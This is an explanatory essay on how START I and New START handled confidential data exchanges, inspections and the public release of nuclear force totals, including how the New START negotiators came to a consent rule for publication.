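# Confidential data exchange and public totals in START I and New START, and whether the model suits classified AI programs

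## What the treaties counted and who was told

START I and New START (START stands for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and of the Soviet Union, later Russia. Both required a data exchange twice a year, in which each government gave the other a detailed, base-by-base list of its missiles, submarines and bombers. Under START I, most of this detail became public after three months. Under New START, a government could publish only three totals about the other side's forces unless the other side agreed to more. Rival states with classified AI programs might also want to tell each other a good deal and outsiders little, and the missile treaties provide some thirty years of precedent.

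The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on 31 July 1991. By the time it entered into force on 5 December 1994, the Soviet Union had broken up and the treaty had five parties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* lists them as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. START I expired on 5 December 2009. The United States and Russia signed New START on 8 April 2010, brought it into force on 5 February 2011 and extended it for five years in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

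START I and New START had different rules for recording and publishing data. START I listed each side's declared data in a Memorandum of Understanding (MOU). New START had no MOU; its parties exchanged a database, with categories set in Part Two of the treaty's Protocol. New START also allowed each party to publish only totals for the other side, and START I had no rule this strict.

### Missiles, bombers and launchers

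Both treaties covered the same three kinds of delivery vehicles, the arms control term for the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear warheads, the parts that explode. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) launch from land. The American Minuteman III stands in an underground silo, while Russia also carries some of its ICBMs on large trucks. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), such as the American Trident II, launch from tubes in a submarine's hull. Heavy bombers, such as the American B-52 and the Russian Tu-95, are long-range aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs or cruise missiles. One ballistic missile can carry several warheads, each in its own reentry vehicle, a cone-shaped container that protects it from the heat of coming back through the atmosphere.

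A launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. A spare missile in a warehouse cannot be fired until someone loads it into a launcher, so both treaties distinguish between deployed and non-deployed weapons. Roughly, a missile is deployed when it sits in an operational launcher, and under New START a launcher is deployed when it has a missile in it. If a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to notify the other side. A bomber became non-deployed while it was in a repair or production plant.

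START I used a cruder rule, counting an emptied silo as full until its owner blew it up or dug it out. The United States emptied 50 Peacekeeper silos by 2005 and 50 Minuteman III silos by 2008, but all 100 still counted when the treaty expired, according to *The New START Treaty* (2022), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

### The limits and the counting rules

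Each treaty gave the parties seven years from entry into force to come down to its final limits.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 1,600 | 700 |
| Warheads | 6,000, attributed by type | 1,550, counted on missiles, plus one per deployed bomber |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed together | no overall limit | 800 |
| Limits within the warhead total | 4,900 on ballistic missiles, including 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs | none |

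The sub-limits in START I reflect American worries of the 1980s. US negotiators regarded the Soviet Union's very large ICBMs as destabilizing, and they doubted they could find and count missiles that moved on trucks and trains. By 2010 those worries had eased, and New START left each side to choose its own mix of weapons. It also added the limit of 800. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary US officials prepared for the Senate, explains that a country with a large reserve of empty launchers could otherwise fill them quickly and "break out" of the other two limits.

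The word "warhead" means something different in each treaty. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads instead of counting the warheads actually on it. This number, usually the largest with which the owner had tested the missile, was written into the MOU. A country's total was its launchers of each type multiplied by the number for that type, added up across all types. A missile that carried fewer warheads than its number still counted in full. Within limits, the owner could lower the number for some types by formally removing warheads from them. The Soviet Union did this with the submarine missile that NATO called the SS-N-18, taking it from seven warheads to three, so that sixteen of these missiles added 48 to the Soviet total instead of 112.

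START I counted many bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could. Under the U.S. State Department's text of the *START Treaty*, each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to twenty. Each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight but could carry up to sixteen. A bomber with only gravity bombs and short-range missiles counted as one, though it might carry sixteen or more.

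New START changed the rule for missiles and kept a simpler version of it for bombers. Each ballistic missile counted for the number of reentry vehicles actually on it, so two identical missiles in neighboring silos could count differently, and the figure for one missile could change from year to year. Every deployed bomber counted as one warhead. Counting only the weapons actually loaded would have given zero, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. The Senate commentary justified the figure of one as a balance between that fact and the weapons stored near the runways, and argued that bombers deserve lenient treatment because they are too slow for a surprise first strike. The Congressional Research Service calls the number arbitrary.

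The two warhead limits are therefore hard to compare. Fifty B-52s with cruise missiles could carry up to 1,000 warheads, but START I counted them as 500 and New START as 50. The total falls by 450 between the treaties without anyone dismantling a weapon. Neither total gives the size of a country's nuclear arsenal, since both exclude warheads in storage. In New START, a "warhead" is formally "a unit of account, not a physical item", and a reentry vehicle carrying a conventional explosive also counts as one.

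The change of counting rule also made each side rely more on the other's declarations. Under START I, an American analyst who knew the number of Russian silos, submarine tubes and bombers could calculate the Russian warhead total by multiplication. The New START count was more realistic, but nobody outside Russia could calculate it. Russia declared a number, and the United States checked samples.

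### Why a limit needs a declaration

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between START I and New START, contained little more than a limit. It required each side to reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads but did not define that term. The United States counted bomber weapons stored near their aircraft, while Russia counted no bomber weapons. Each government had to report a total only once, on 31 December 2012, but New START replaced the treaty before then.

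START I and New START had common definitions and a way to check the numbers. Each side relied partly on its national technical means, its own satellites and other remote sensors. This required no cooperation beyond a promise not to jam or blind the other side's sensors, or to hide weapons from them in ways that impeded verification, though customary covers and shelters at missile bases were allowed. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, recounts that the parties later added cooperative measures such as data exchanges and on-site inspections. In the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), Edward Ifft judges satellites effective for monitoring ICBM silos, submarines and heavy bombers. But a missile with one warhead under its nose cone looks much like a missile with three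 from orbit, and Ifft adds that without inspections the ability to monitor deployed warheads is deteriorating.

The declaration gives the other side specific claims to check. Suppose an American satellite photographs a spare missile at a Russian depot. Without a list, analysts cannot tell whether Russia is entitled to keep it there. With the New START database, they can look up the depot. If the depot is missing from the list, or the database places that missile elsewhere, Russia has broken the treaty. A government that wants to cheat has to keep its false entry consistent with every photograph the other side takes and everything an inspector may see, without knowing in advance what those will be.

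Several details of the exchange served this purpose. The parties updated the full data every six months and sent notifications in between, most within five days of a change. A party had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory, which helped the other side track the missile by satellite. Each missile and bomber under New START carried a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, which inspectors could read and compare with the database. START I had required identifiers only for mobile ICBMs.

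Inspections closed the gap that satellites left. New START allowed each side up to 18 a year. Ten could go to operating bases, where the procedure for missiles ran as follows:

1. The hosts briefed the inspectors on how many warheads sat on each missile at the base.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The hosts opened it, with covers over the reentry vehicles to hide their design.
4. The inspectors counted the shapes under the covers and compared the result with the number the hosts had given for that missile.

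The order matters because the hosts had to commit themselves before they knew which missile the inspectors would pick. The inspectors never counted the whole force and did not need to. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, a single random pick would have a 10 percent chance of exposing the cheating, and ten independent picks would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of exposing it at least once. This is an idealized case, since some of the ten inspections would go to bomber bases, but few governments would accept a risk of that order to gain a handful of warheads. START I inspectors had an easier task because they checked only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number for its type.

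The remaining eight inspections covered storage depots, test ranges and similar places, as well as formerly declared sites that a party had since closed. At both kinds of site, inspectors confirmed the declared data, which included checking that nothing undeclared was there. New START gave no right to search a place that had never been on the list, so the parties still relied on satellites and other intelligence to find a wholly secret base. START I had gone somewhat further, with inspections to check for covert assembly of mobile missiles and permanent monitoring at the gates of the plants that made them. Months passed between missiles at the Russian plant in Votkinsk, where one American found the work "very monotonous".

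Both treaties also let the parties keep inspectors away from certain secrets. The data listed a submarine under overhaul at its home base instead of at the shipyard, so that neither party had to let foreign inspectors into the yard. The negotiators accepted this because satellites can generally track submarines.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the American commentary on the START I data, states that including a figure in the MOU did not mean the parties agreed to it, with a few exceptions such as the initial warhead numbers for each missile type. Either party could challenge the rest. The parties could raise such disputes in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission under START I and in the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START.

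### The partner, the legislature and the public

The treaty partner received the most information. A full set of New START data ran to about 100 pages, by Ifft's estimate, and some 2,000 notifications a year kept it current. The two governments exchanged these notifications through dedicated offices, one in the State Department in Washington and one in the Russian Ministry of Defense. Each government could share the data internally with people who needed it for their work, a right that START I expressly protected.

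Legislators had to decide whether to approve the treaty, which meant judging whether its checks would be good enough. The US Senate gave its consent to New START on 22 December 2010, by 71 votes to 26, and both houses of the Russian parliament approved it the next month. The American standard has been whether a treaty is "effectively verifiable", which in the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* means confidence that the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. A senator cannot judge that from the limits alone, and may need to know things about American intelligence that Russia must never learn. A legislature therefore needs a different kind of information than the treaty partner receives.

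How much the public learned depended on the treaty. START I gave each party the right to publish the original MOU data on both sides' forces as of 1 September 1990, except for geographic coordinates and site diagrams. Article VII of New START let the parties publish the total for each of the treaty's three limits. Each party could also release data on its own forces, but needed the other party's agreement to release anything more about that party's forces.

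The treaties could therefore give a rival's military information that a government's own citizens did not have. The New START database gave the number of warheads on the missiles at each American ICBM base. Russian officers could read that number twice a year and send inspectors to check it, but the American public could learn it only if Washington chose to publish it. Nearly all the notifications the two governments exchanged were also, as Ifft writes, "handled as classified".

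## START I: detailed data made public after three months

The parties to START I declared their forces in the MOU, which had four sections of totals and ten annexes of detail. Annexes A, B and C covered land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, base by base, and the main totals were sums of these entries. Annex D covered missiles at space launch sites. Annex E listed closed facilities and was empty at signature. Annexes F, G and H gave the dimensions and other technical characteristics of missiles, bombers and the nuclear cruise missiles that bombers carry. Annex I listed missiles on static display, the names each side used for the other's weapons, the factories under permanent monitoring and the flight routes for inspectors' aircraft. Annex J set rules for coordinates, site diagrams and photographs.

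The U.S. State Department's *Annex J Other Requirements* requires sharp black-and-white photographs in which the weapon fills at least 80 percent of the frame, with a gauge striped in half-metre sections beside it. The gauge would let anyone with the photograph measure the missile.

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments had never exchanged so much data before, and the MOU covered some facilities that inspectors had no right to visit. In the MOU, the Soviet Union declared 37 fixed test launchers. The treaty would allow only 25 from the day it entered into force, so the Soviet Union had to cut 12 before then.

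### What the MOU listed for one missile base

The entry for a base with truck-mounted missiles shows how detailed the data was. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, a US government commentary republished by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, lists the headings. The country that owned the base listed the deployed missiles and launchers for the whole base and defined its deployment area, the territory in which the trucks could drive. For each restricted area, a garrison of at most five square kilometres and ten launchers, it listed the missiles, the launchers and the fixed structures that sheltered them. It also listed the maintenance facility, with its spare missiles, spare launchers and training equipment.

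The United States had no such base, so its entry under these headings was "NONE". If it had built one, it would have had to fill in every heading that the Soviet Union did.

In the MOU data for 1 July 2009, the Russian base at Teykovo, north-east of Moscow, had four restricted areas:

| Restricted area | Deployed launchers | Deployed missiles | Missile type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teykovo-1 | 3 | 3 | SS-25 (Topol) |
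| Teykovo-2 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Teykovo-3 | 9 | 9 | Topol-M |
| Teykovo-4 | 6 | 6 | Topol-M |

Both types counted as carrying one warhead, so Teykovo added 18 launchers and 18 warheads to the Russian totals. The MOU listed no launchers at Teykovo-2, which had previously held nine SS-25 launchers. Their removal let outside observers guess that Russia was making room for its next mobile missile, the RS-24. The MOU also listed spare silo-based Topol-Ms away from the bases, one at the Votkinsk factory and two at a storage site. The public could therefore track, garrison by garrison, how Russia was replacing one generation of missiles with another, with a delay of a few months.

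The entries followed the treaty's counting rules, and a reader who did not know the rules could badly misread them. In January 2009 the United States declared 550 deployed Minuteman IIIs, a figure that evidently included the 100 emptied Minuteman and Peacekeeper silos that still counted under the treaty. In July 2009 it declared 500 Minuteman IIIs and 50 Peacekeepers, although it had not redeployed any Peacekeepers.

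### Updates every six months

The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* required each party to send a complete set of data within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, and a new one within 30 days of the end of every six-month period after that. The first period began on 1 January 1995, the first day of the month after entry into force, so the later sets described the forces as they stood each 1 January and 1 July. Each update initially had to include unchanged data, but the treaty commission later allowed a party to report simply that nothing had changed in annexes D to I.

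The notifications between updates gave the number and type of weapons, their location and the date of the change. Another US government commentary, also hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that notifications were meant to help the other side interpret its satellite data and prepare its inspections. They had to arrive quickly to be useful for this, but the public was not carrying out inspections, so the governments could delay publication without weakening the treaty's checks.

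The parties took small errors seriously. Russian inspectors once noticed an inert mock-up of a Poseidon submarine missile that had stood in the Navy museum in Washington since 1980. The United States had forgotten to list it among its static displays and promised in a formal statement to add it at the next update. The U.S. State Department later published the statement among the treaty's supplemental documents.

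### The rule of 1991

Article VIII, paragraph 6, of the treaty gave the parties the right to publish the original MOU data, except for coordinates and site diagrams. In the U.S. State Department's text, the right also covered the photographs attached to the MOU, and coordinates and diagrams could be published if the two sides agreed. The parties would consult about publishing anything else they exchanged under the treaty.

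In late 1990, the two sides chose 1 September 1990 as the cut-off date so that each would have time to study the other's figures before signing. By the time the treaty entered into force in December 1994, the only data that anyone had a clear right to publish was more than four years old and described the forces of the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. The treaty committed the parties only to discuss releasing the updates, which would show the public whether the reductions were happening.

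The Soviet Union requested the ban on publishing coordinates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, also a US government commentary, explains that the coordinates of American facilities were normally unclassified, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep those of its sensitive sites from the public. The site diagrams had coordinates printed on them, so the parties withheld the diagrams too. The US Senate received the coordinates and diagrams in full, with a classified analysis.

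This ban kept coordinates and site diagrams from Soviet citizens, third countries and the press. It can hardly have been aimed at American war planners, who received the coordinates and whose satellites had photographed the sites for decades. Most of the declared positions were also too coarse for aiming a warhead at a hardened silo, because Annex J had the parties round them to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, and a minute of latitude is almost two kilometres. Under a later addition to Annex J, the ban applied only to the receiving side, so a government remained free to publish coordinates and diagrams of its own bases.

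### The release rule of May 1994

The promised consultations took place in the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission and ended with its Agreement 17 on 4 May 1994, seven months before the treaty entered into force. The result became Annex 1 to the Notification Protocol. The U.S. State Department's text, *Annex 1 Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications*, revised to May 2002, bars each party from publishing the original wording of another party's notification. It also bars publishing the information in any notification unless the annex allows it. The annex lists 153 kinds of message and allows the information in most of them to be released.

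| Class | Kinds of message | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Never releasable | 24 | accidental loss of a weapon; missile flight tests; requests to display bombers in the open; messages about commission meetings |
| Releasable after three months | 100 | MOU data at entry into force and every six-month update; construction of a new silo; completed elimination of bombers; announcements of inspections |
| Releasable after three months unless the providing state objects | 29 | movements and dispersals of mobile missiles; major exercises with bombers; transfers to a third state; development of a new kind of strategic weapon |
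| Details removed from every message | not applicable | names and passport numbers; geographic coordinates |

The first two items on the three-month list are the data exchanged at entry into force and the six-monthly MOU update. Their inclusion settled the question that Article VIII had left open. Once three months had passed, the United States could publish the number of missiles at Teykovo without Russia's consent, and Russia could do the same for an American base, a default that New START later reversed.

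The three months ran from the end of the activity that a message described, not from the day the message arrived. MOU data as of 1 July could therefore be published on 1 October, roughly two months after the other government received it, around the end of July. The gap could be much longer for a slow activity. Each February the parties told each other how many missiles and bombers they planned to have at the end of the year. If the planned changes count as the "activity", the forecast could be published only after those changes had happened.

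A message in the class that allowed objections was released unless a state objected. To object, a state had to notify the others, and it could set a period of secrecy or block publication "until further notice". It did not have to give a reason, so in effect it had an unlimited veto.

Each side had to remove personal details and coordinates from the other's data before publishing it, whatever class the data belonged to. It could publish the other's list of inspectors after three months, but without names or passport numbers, so the list would have revealed little. It could also announce that the other had begun a new silo and give the name of the base and the type of missile, but not the silo's coordinates.

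Annex 1 doesn't explain why it sorts the information as it does, so we can only guess why some of it stays secret permanently. A government might not want the world to learn from a rival that it had lost a nuclear missile in an accident. The parties would also find it harder to speak frankly in the commission if either could publish what was said. Each party could ask the other to display bombers or mobile launchers in the open so that satellites could count them, and a record of those requests might show which bases puzzled the requesting party's analysts.

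### Why movements were more sensitive than totals

A base total gives the number of missiles a country has at a base. A movement notice also shows how the country operates them, which matters much more for mobile missiles than for missiles in silos. Silos cannot be hidden, so a country loses little when the public learns that they exist. A missile on a truck survives an attack because the attacker does not know where it is.

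Under the U.S. State Department's notification text, a party moving deployed mobile launchers from one base to another gave at least 24 hours' notice of the departure, stating the number of launchers, the origin, the destination and the date. It sent a second notice within 48 hours of arrival. For road-mobile missiles travelling outside their deployment area, the second notice also listed locations from the journey, at least one for every four days. A single notice is out of date after three months because the launchers have arrived, but someone who collected notices for years could work out the usual roads, the daily distances and the time a unit needs to return to its garrison after an exercise. That information would still help in tracking the launchers during a crisis. A fixed delay does not prevent this, which is presumably why the negotiators let the owner object.

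Spare, or non-deployed, missiles fit the same explanation. When one completed a journey, its owner reported the number and type, both facilities, both dates and the mode of transport. This notice was about as detailed as the one for a deployed launcher, but it was in the ordinary three-month class, with no right to object. A missile on its way to a warehouse has no launcher, and no country relies on it to survive a surprise attack. Similarly, a bomber's visit to another base for more than a day was in the ordinary class, while the start of a major strategic exercise with bombers was in the class that allowed objections.

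The sorting was not entirely consistent. The owner could object to publication of the movements of rail-mobile test launchers, although these were not deployed weapons. The parties also kept the initial list of unique identifiers for mobile ICBMs permanently secret, because outsiders could have used the numbers to track individual missiles. But individual transit notices for these missiles also contained the identifier, and the annex, read literally, allowed that information to be published after three months. The negotiators either overlooked this or cared only about the complete list.

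The parties foresaw that the list of messages would grow. Before using a new notification, they had to agree on whether it could be made public. They added several in this way, including one about changes to a facility's boundary, which they agreed to keep permanently secret. The commission also kept some of its own work private. The U.S. Department of Defense includes number 17, on releasability, in its public list of the commission's agreements, but describes number 3, on corrections to coordinates, as confidential and omits it from the website.

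### How publication worked in practice

The rule gave each government a right to publish, and no duty. How much the public could find out therefore depended on what the governments chose to do, and the American practice was generous but a little inconvenient. The State Department published summary totals for each party, broken down by type of weapon. Here are the main lines for 1 January 2009, from the U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*:

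| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs | 469 | 550 |
| Deployed SLBMs | 268 | 432 |
| Deployed heavy bombers | 77 | 216 |
| Total delivery vehicles | 814 | 1,198 |
| Attributed warheads | 3,909 | 5,576 |

Readers could break these numbers down by weapon type. Russia had 104 SS-18s, its largest missile, each counted as ten warheads, so they made up 1,040 of the 3,909 warheads, more than a quarter. Its 77 bombers, counted as eight warheads each, added 616. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had no strategic weapons left, but they were still parties and submitted data, and the fact sheet has a page of zeros or "NONE" for each.

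The summary omitted the base-by-base entries. For those, the fact sheet referred readers to the department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, which supplied the complete unclassified MOU data on request. The online edition of the treaty in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex J. Other Requirements* also left out the rest of the MOU, which readers had to request. People who knew about the data obtained it. The Arms Control Association, for example, compared the warheads declared for September 1990 with those for July 1997 to show how far reductions had come. But fewer people see a document they must request than one on a website, and the State Department put the MOUs for July 2009 online only when the treaty was about to expire.

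The United States and Russia released that final set at the beginning of October 2009, as soon as the three months were over. Colonel Sergei Ryzhkov, the first deputy head of the Russian centre that handled the notifications, had already told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that Russia had 811 launchers and 3,906 warheads under START rules. Read literally, the 1994 rule applied to a government's own notifications as well as to those it received. But a government knows its own totals independently of the notifications, and his remarks suggest that the Russian military did not consider these two national totals much of a secret.

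### Nuclear cruise missiles at sea

Sea-launched cruise missiles had a separate arrangement. These are small, jet-powered weapons fired from ships and submarines, some with nuclear warheads and some with conventional ones. For most of the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted START to cover the nuclear ones. The United States refused, arguing that they were not strategic weapons and that no one could verify a limit on them. As a compromise, the American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister exchanged identically worded declarations on 31 July 1991, the day the treaty was signed.

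Once a year, each side would declare the maximum number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres that it planned to deploy in each of the next five years. It could revise the plan the following year, but the number could never exceed 880. If the United States announced in 1992 that it would deploy 300 missiles in 1994, it could raise or lower that number in 1993. These declarations were politically, not legally, binding. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US commentary, international law does not govern a political promise, and a state can withdraw from one without legal penalty, although it should expect a political response if it breaks its word.

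The cap of 880 did not constrain the United States, which neither had nor planned to have that many such missiles. It also applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines, so each side could keep any number on land. The forecasts were more useful than the limit because they gave each navy some warning of the other's plans.

The text of the declarations was public, including the number 880. The parties kept two kinds of information private:

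- They exchanged lists of the classes of ships and submarines able to carry the missiles, and agreed not to make the lists public.
- They exchanged yearly numbers of deployed nuclear missiles with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometres "on a confidential basis". These missiles did not count toward the 880.

Only the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles in the shorter range. The United States wanted them declared because they could hit targets on the American coast, while the Soviet Union wanted to declare nothing below 600 kilometres. Confidentiality helped the two sides compromise by letting the American navy, but not the public, know the number of missiles.

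The commentary mentions no duty either to keep the yearly figures on long-range missiles secret or to publish them. This soon made little difference, because in September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would take all tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines, and President Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar announcement a week later. The first declarations were due when the treaty entered into force, three years after these announcements, and the commentary predicted that both sides would declare zero.

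Inspectors could not check a declaration of zero nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles. The United States had promised to keep looking for effective ways to verify the declarations, but the commentary reports that nobody had found any. A satellite or a base visit could expose a false number in the MOU, but a false number for cruise missiles at sea would probably have gone unnoticed. The exchanges ended with START in December 2009. Lewis (2012), in *SLCM Data Exchanges Revisited*, wanted the two countries to resume them with the old text, because the United States had retired its last nuclear sea-launched cruise missile while there were concerns that Russia still deployed some. As a later step, he suggested looking at whether New START's unique identifiers could be extended to cruise missiles.

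## New START: why the detailed data became confidential

Under New START, each government learned more about the other's nuclear forces than it had under START I, but the public learned much less. This was partly because the parties now had to declare how many warheads were actually on their missiles, and neither government wanted those numbers published base by base.

### What each side declared

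Part Two of the Protocol divided the data into nine sections. Section I set general rules, and Section II gave each country's three totals. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that these totals were sums of the entries in Sections III to VI, which covered land-based missiles, submarine missiles, bombers and space launch sites by location. Sections VII and VIII gave the technical characteristics of missiles and mobile launchers, and the features that distinguish bomber variants. Section IX contained lists such as the sites open to inspection, the sites exempt from it, and the airports and flight routes inspectors used. A party entered three dashes where it had nothing to declare and three asterisks where it would supply the data later.

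Under New START, each country declared the deployed missiles at each of its ICBM bases, the warheads on them, the spare missiles, and the launchers with and without missiles. Suppose a base had 150 silos, two of them empty for maintenance, and 160 warheads on its 148 missiles. If START I attributed three warheads to each missile of that type, it would have counted 150 missiles and 450 warheads. The New START entry would have listed 148 missiles, 160 warheads and two non-deployed launchers, showing what the base could actually have fired that day.

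The difference was larger for submarines. START I counted one missile for every deployed launch tube, even if the tube was empty. A submarine in dry dock for an overhaul, with all 24 tubes empty, therefore added 24 missiles to the START I count and none to the New START count. The other side could use the new figures to estimate how many submarines had missiles aboard on the day of the count.

Section V listed each bomber under its home base and also under its current location, so the same aircraft could appear twice. Only the home base mattered for the limits. For example, retired B-52s waiting to be scrapped at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona still counted as deployed bombers of an air base elsewhere.

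The parties quoted each weapon's unique identifier in certain notifications, although they had disagreed about identifiers during the negotiations. U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva (SFO-GVA-VI)* (2009), a secret American cable that later leaked, describes a meeting about them on 29 October 2009. The American draft tied identifiers to mobile ICBMs and put the provision in the article on satellites. Admiral Kuznetsov, a retired officer on the Russian delegation, objected that satellites cannot read a serial number. He also wanted the same rules for all ICBMs. The final treaty required identifiers on American silo missiles, submarine missiles and bombers too. That fits Kuznetsov's position, but the cable was written before the parties settled the issue, so it doesn't show how they did.

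Pavel Podvig, an analyst who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, wrote in March 2011 that the New START exchange was in many important ways more detailed than the old one. He was right, but he wrongly expected the data to include the number of warheads on each deployed missile. Part Two required warhead numbers by base, and a government gave the figures for individual missiles only to inspectors who had already arrived at the base.

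START I required some data that was less useful under New START. START I limited the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 tonnes, and its MOU had a section for throw-weight data. Throw-weight is roughly the mass a missile can carry toward its targets. New START did not limit it.

### When and how the data changed hands

The parties exchanged site diagrams first, within 45 days of signing the treaty, by 23 May 2010. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011. The parties then had 45 days, until 22 March, to exchange data on their forces as of 5 February and photographs of any weapon types they had not photographed for START I. Inspections could begin 60 days after the treaty took effect, so each side had at least two weeks to study the other's declarations first.

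From then on, the full sets described the forces on 1 March and 1 September, and each party had 30 days to deliver them. Each party reported most changes between sets within five days, but according to the Senate commentary, they had to report changes in warhead numbers only in the six-monthly sets. Suppose that on 10 March Russia replaced a missile carrying one warhead at a base with a missile carrying four. The United States would learn about the new missile within days, but it would see the base's new warhead figure only in the September data, unless its inspectors visited first.

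The two governments exchanged the data and notifications through dedicated offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Diplomats handled a few other messages, such as a notice that a site was temporarily closed to inspectors. Either government could also send extra notifications if it thought they would strengthen confidence in the treaty.

### Article VII, paragraphs 5 to 7

Three paragraphs of the treaty governed what the parties could publish. Paragraph 5 required them to consult in the treaty commission about releasing information obtained while implementing the treaty, and neither could release it until both agreed. This covered anything one side learned from the other through the database, notifications or inspections. Paragraph 5 also gave each party the right to publish data on its own forces. The United States could therefore have published nearly all the entries for its own bases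 the day it sent them to Russia, but it needed Russia's consent to publish any entry for a Russian base.

Paragraph 6 barred the parties from publishing the most sensitive material unless they agreed to it in the commission. This material covered geographic coordinates, unique identifiers, site diagrams, and diagrams of coastlines and waters. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* makes no exception for a party's own coordinates and identifiers, so read literally, it stopped the United States from publishing the identifiers of its own missiles. Podvig also read it this way and thought the restriction harmless. One of his readers pointed out that the coordinates of the launch sites were already publicly available online.

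Paragraph 7 made an exception to paragraph 5 for the aggregate totals. Either government could publish all three totals for both countries without asking the other or waiting. The treaty says the parties "may" release them, so a government could also choose not to.

| Data | START I, after 1994 | New START |
|---|---|---|
| National totals | after three months | at any time |
| The other side's forces, base by base | after three months | only if both agree |
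| A party's own forces, base by base | after three months, read literally | at any time |
| Coordinates and site diagrams | closed to the receiving side | closed to both sides unless they agree |
| Unique identifiers | initial list never | only if both agree |

New START was more permissive than START I in two of these rows, since it abolished the waiting period for totals and for a party's own data. The important change was to the default in the second row. A government's base data had become public after three months under START I unless the government acted, but under New START it stayed secret until the government chose to release it.

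The wording of the two treaties differed less than this result suggests. START I's default came from its treaty commission in 1994, not from the treaty itself. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission could have agreed on a similar rule, but its published agreements contain no such rule. *Agreement Number 1* (2012) concerns equipment for playing back telemetry, the measurements that a missile broadcasts in flight. The next six, signed by April 2017, cover other telemetry questions and inspection tools, such as radiation detectors and tamper-proof seals.

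### Who wanted the change

The best evidence is in the leaked cables. At the meeting of 29 October 2009, Ambassador Ries of the American delegation described a rule much like START I's, under which the parties could publish the data with specific exceptions. For warheads, one of those exceptions, they would release only the totals, every six months. The Russian draft reversed the default, so that nothing could be released "unless otherwise agreed".

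Koshelev, who spoke for Russia, gave a legal reason. Russian law classified all information related to START, with some exceptions, and Russia had never published its six-monthly reports under the Moscow Treaty. He thought the United States faced no such obstacle with its own data. Ries replied that the American side would consider how to address the Russian concern.

The two sides discussed the question again on 20 November, according to U.S. Mission Geneva's *START Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009). Ries offered new language that recognized the need to agree on releases but still provided for publication when the treaty entered into force and at intervals afterwards. Koshelev proposed leaving the whole matter to the first session of the treaty commission. Kuznetsov agreed, because the negotiators had not yet settled what the database would contain and could hardly decide which parts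 to publish.

Dean, another member of the American delegation, said that the United States wanted a right to release information, while Russia wanted each release to depend on consent. A postponement would have favored Russia, because a party that needs consent can't publish anything while the talks continue. One of Dean's colleagues argued that outside observers should be able to learn from the treaty itself what to expect. Koshelev answered that the only firm requirement was to meet the treaty's limits within seven years, and he accepted that both sides had to report on that.

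The American delegation itself favored some secrecy. Ries called the warhead data highly sensitive and wanted the treaty to limit releases to totals. Publishing the New START figure for a base would have revealed how the owner had loaded the missiles there, which START I's attributed warhead numbers had not. A rule that let Washington publish the warhead numbers for each Russian base would presumably also have let Moscow publish them for each American one. This reasoning is not explicit in the cables, but it would explain why the United States, which argued for openness, made an exception for warheads.

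The signed treaty combined parts of both drafts. Russia got the consent rule for everything it declared about its own forces. The United States got the right to publish the totals and whatever it liked about American forces, along with a list of protected items of the kind Ries had wanted. The United States had also proposed an early release between signature and entry into force, but the parties agreed to exchange their first data only after entry into force, so there were no figures to publish before then.

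Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in 2012 that the United States had accepted a Russian demand to stop releasing Russian data. But Podvig reported in the comments on his March 2011 post that American officials had told him that both sides had consented to the secrecy.

The cables support Kristensen on missiles, launchers and bases. In October 2009 the United States wanted to continue publishing these data, Russia did not, and the treaty followed the Russian position. "Mutual consent" is a fair description for warheads, because both delegations wanted only the totals made public. The officials who spoke to Podvig may have been referring to warheads, or they may have meant only that both governments had signed the text. Podvig also doubted that Washington was withholding its own data just because Russia was withholding Russian data. He suspected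 that American officials believed they could get away with it.

Why Russia wanted the change is less clear. Koshelev's legal argument can't be the whole explanation, since detailed Russian data had become public under START I, most recently that same October. If Russian law allowed exceptions for START I, a new treaty could presumably have created more.

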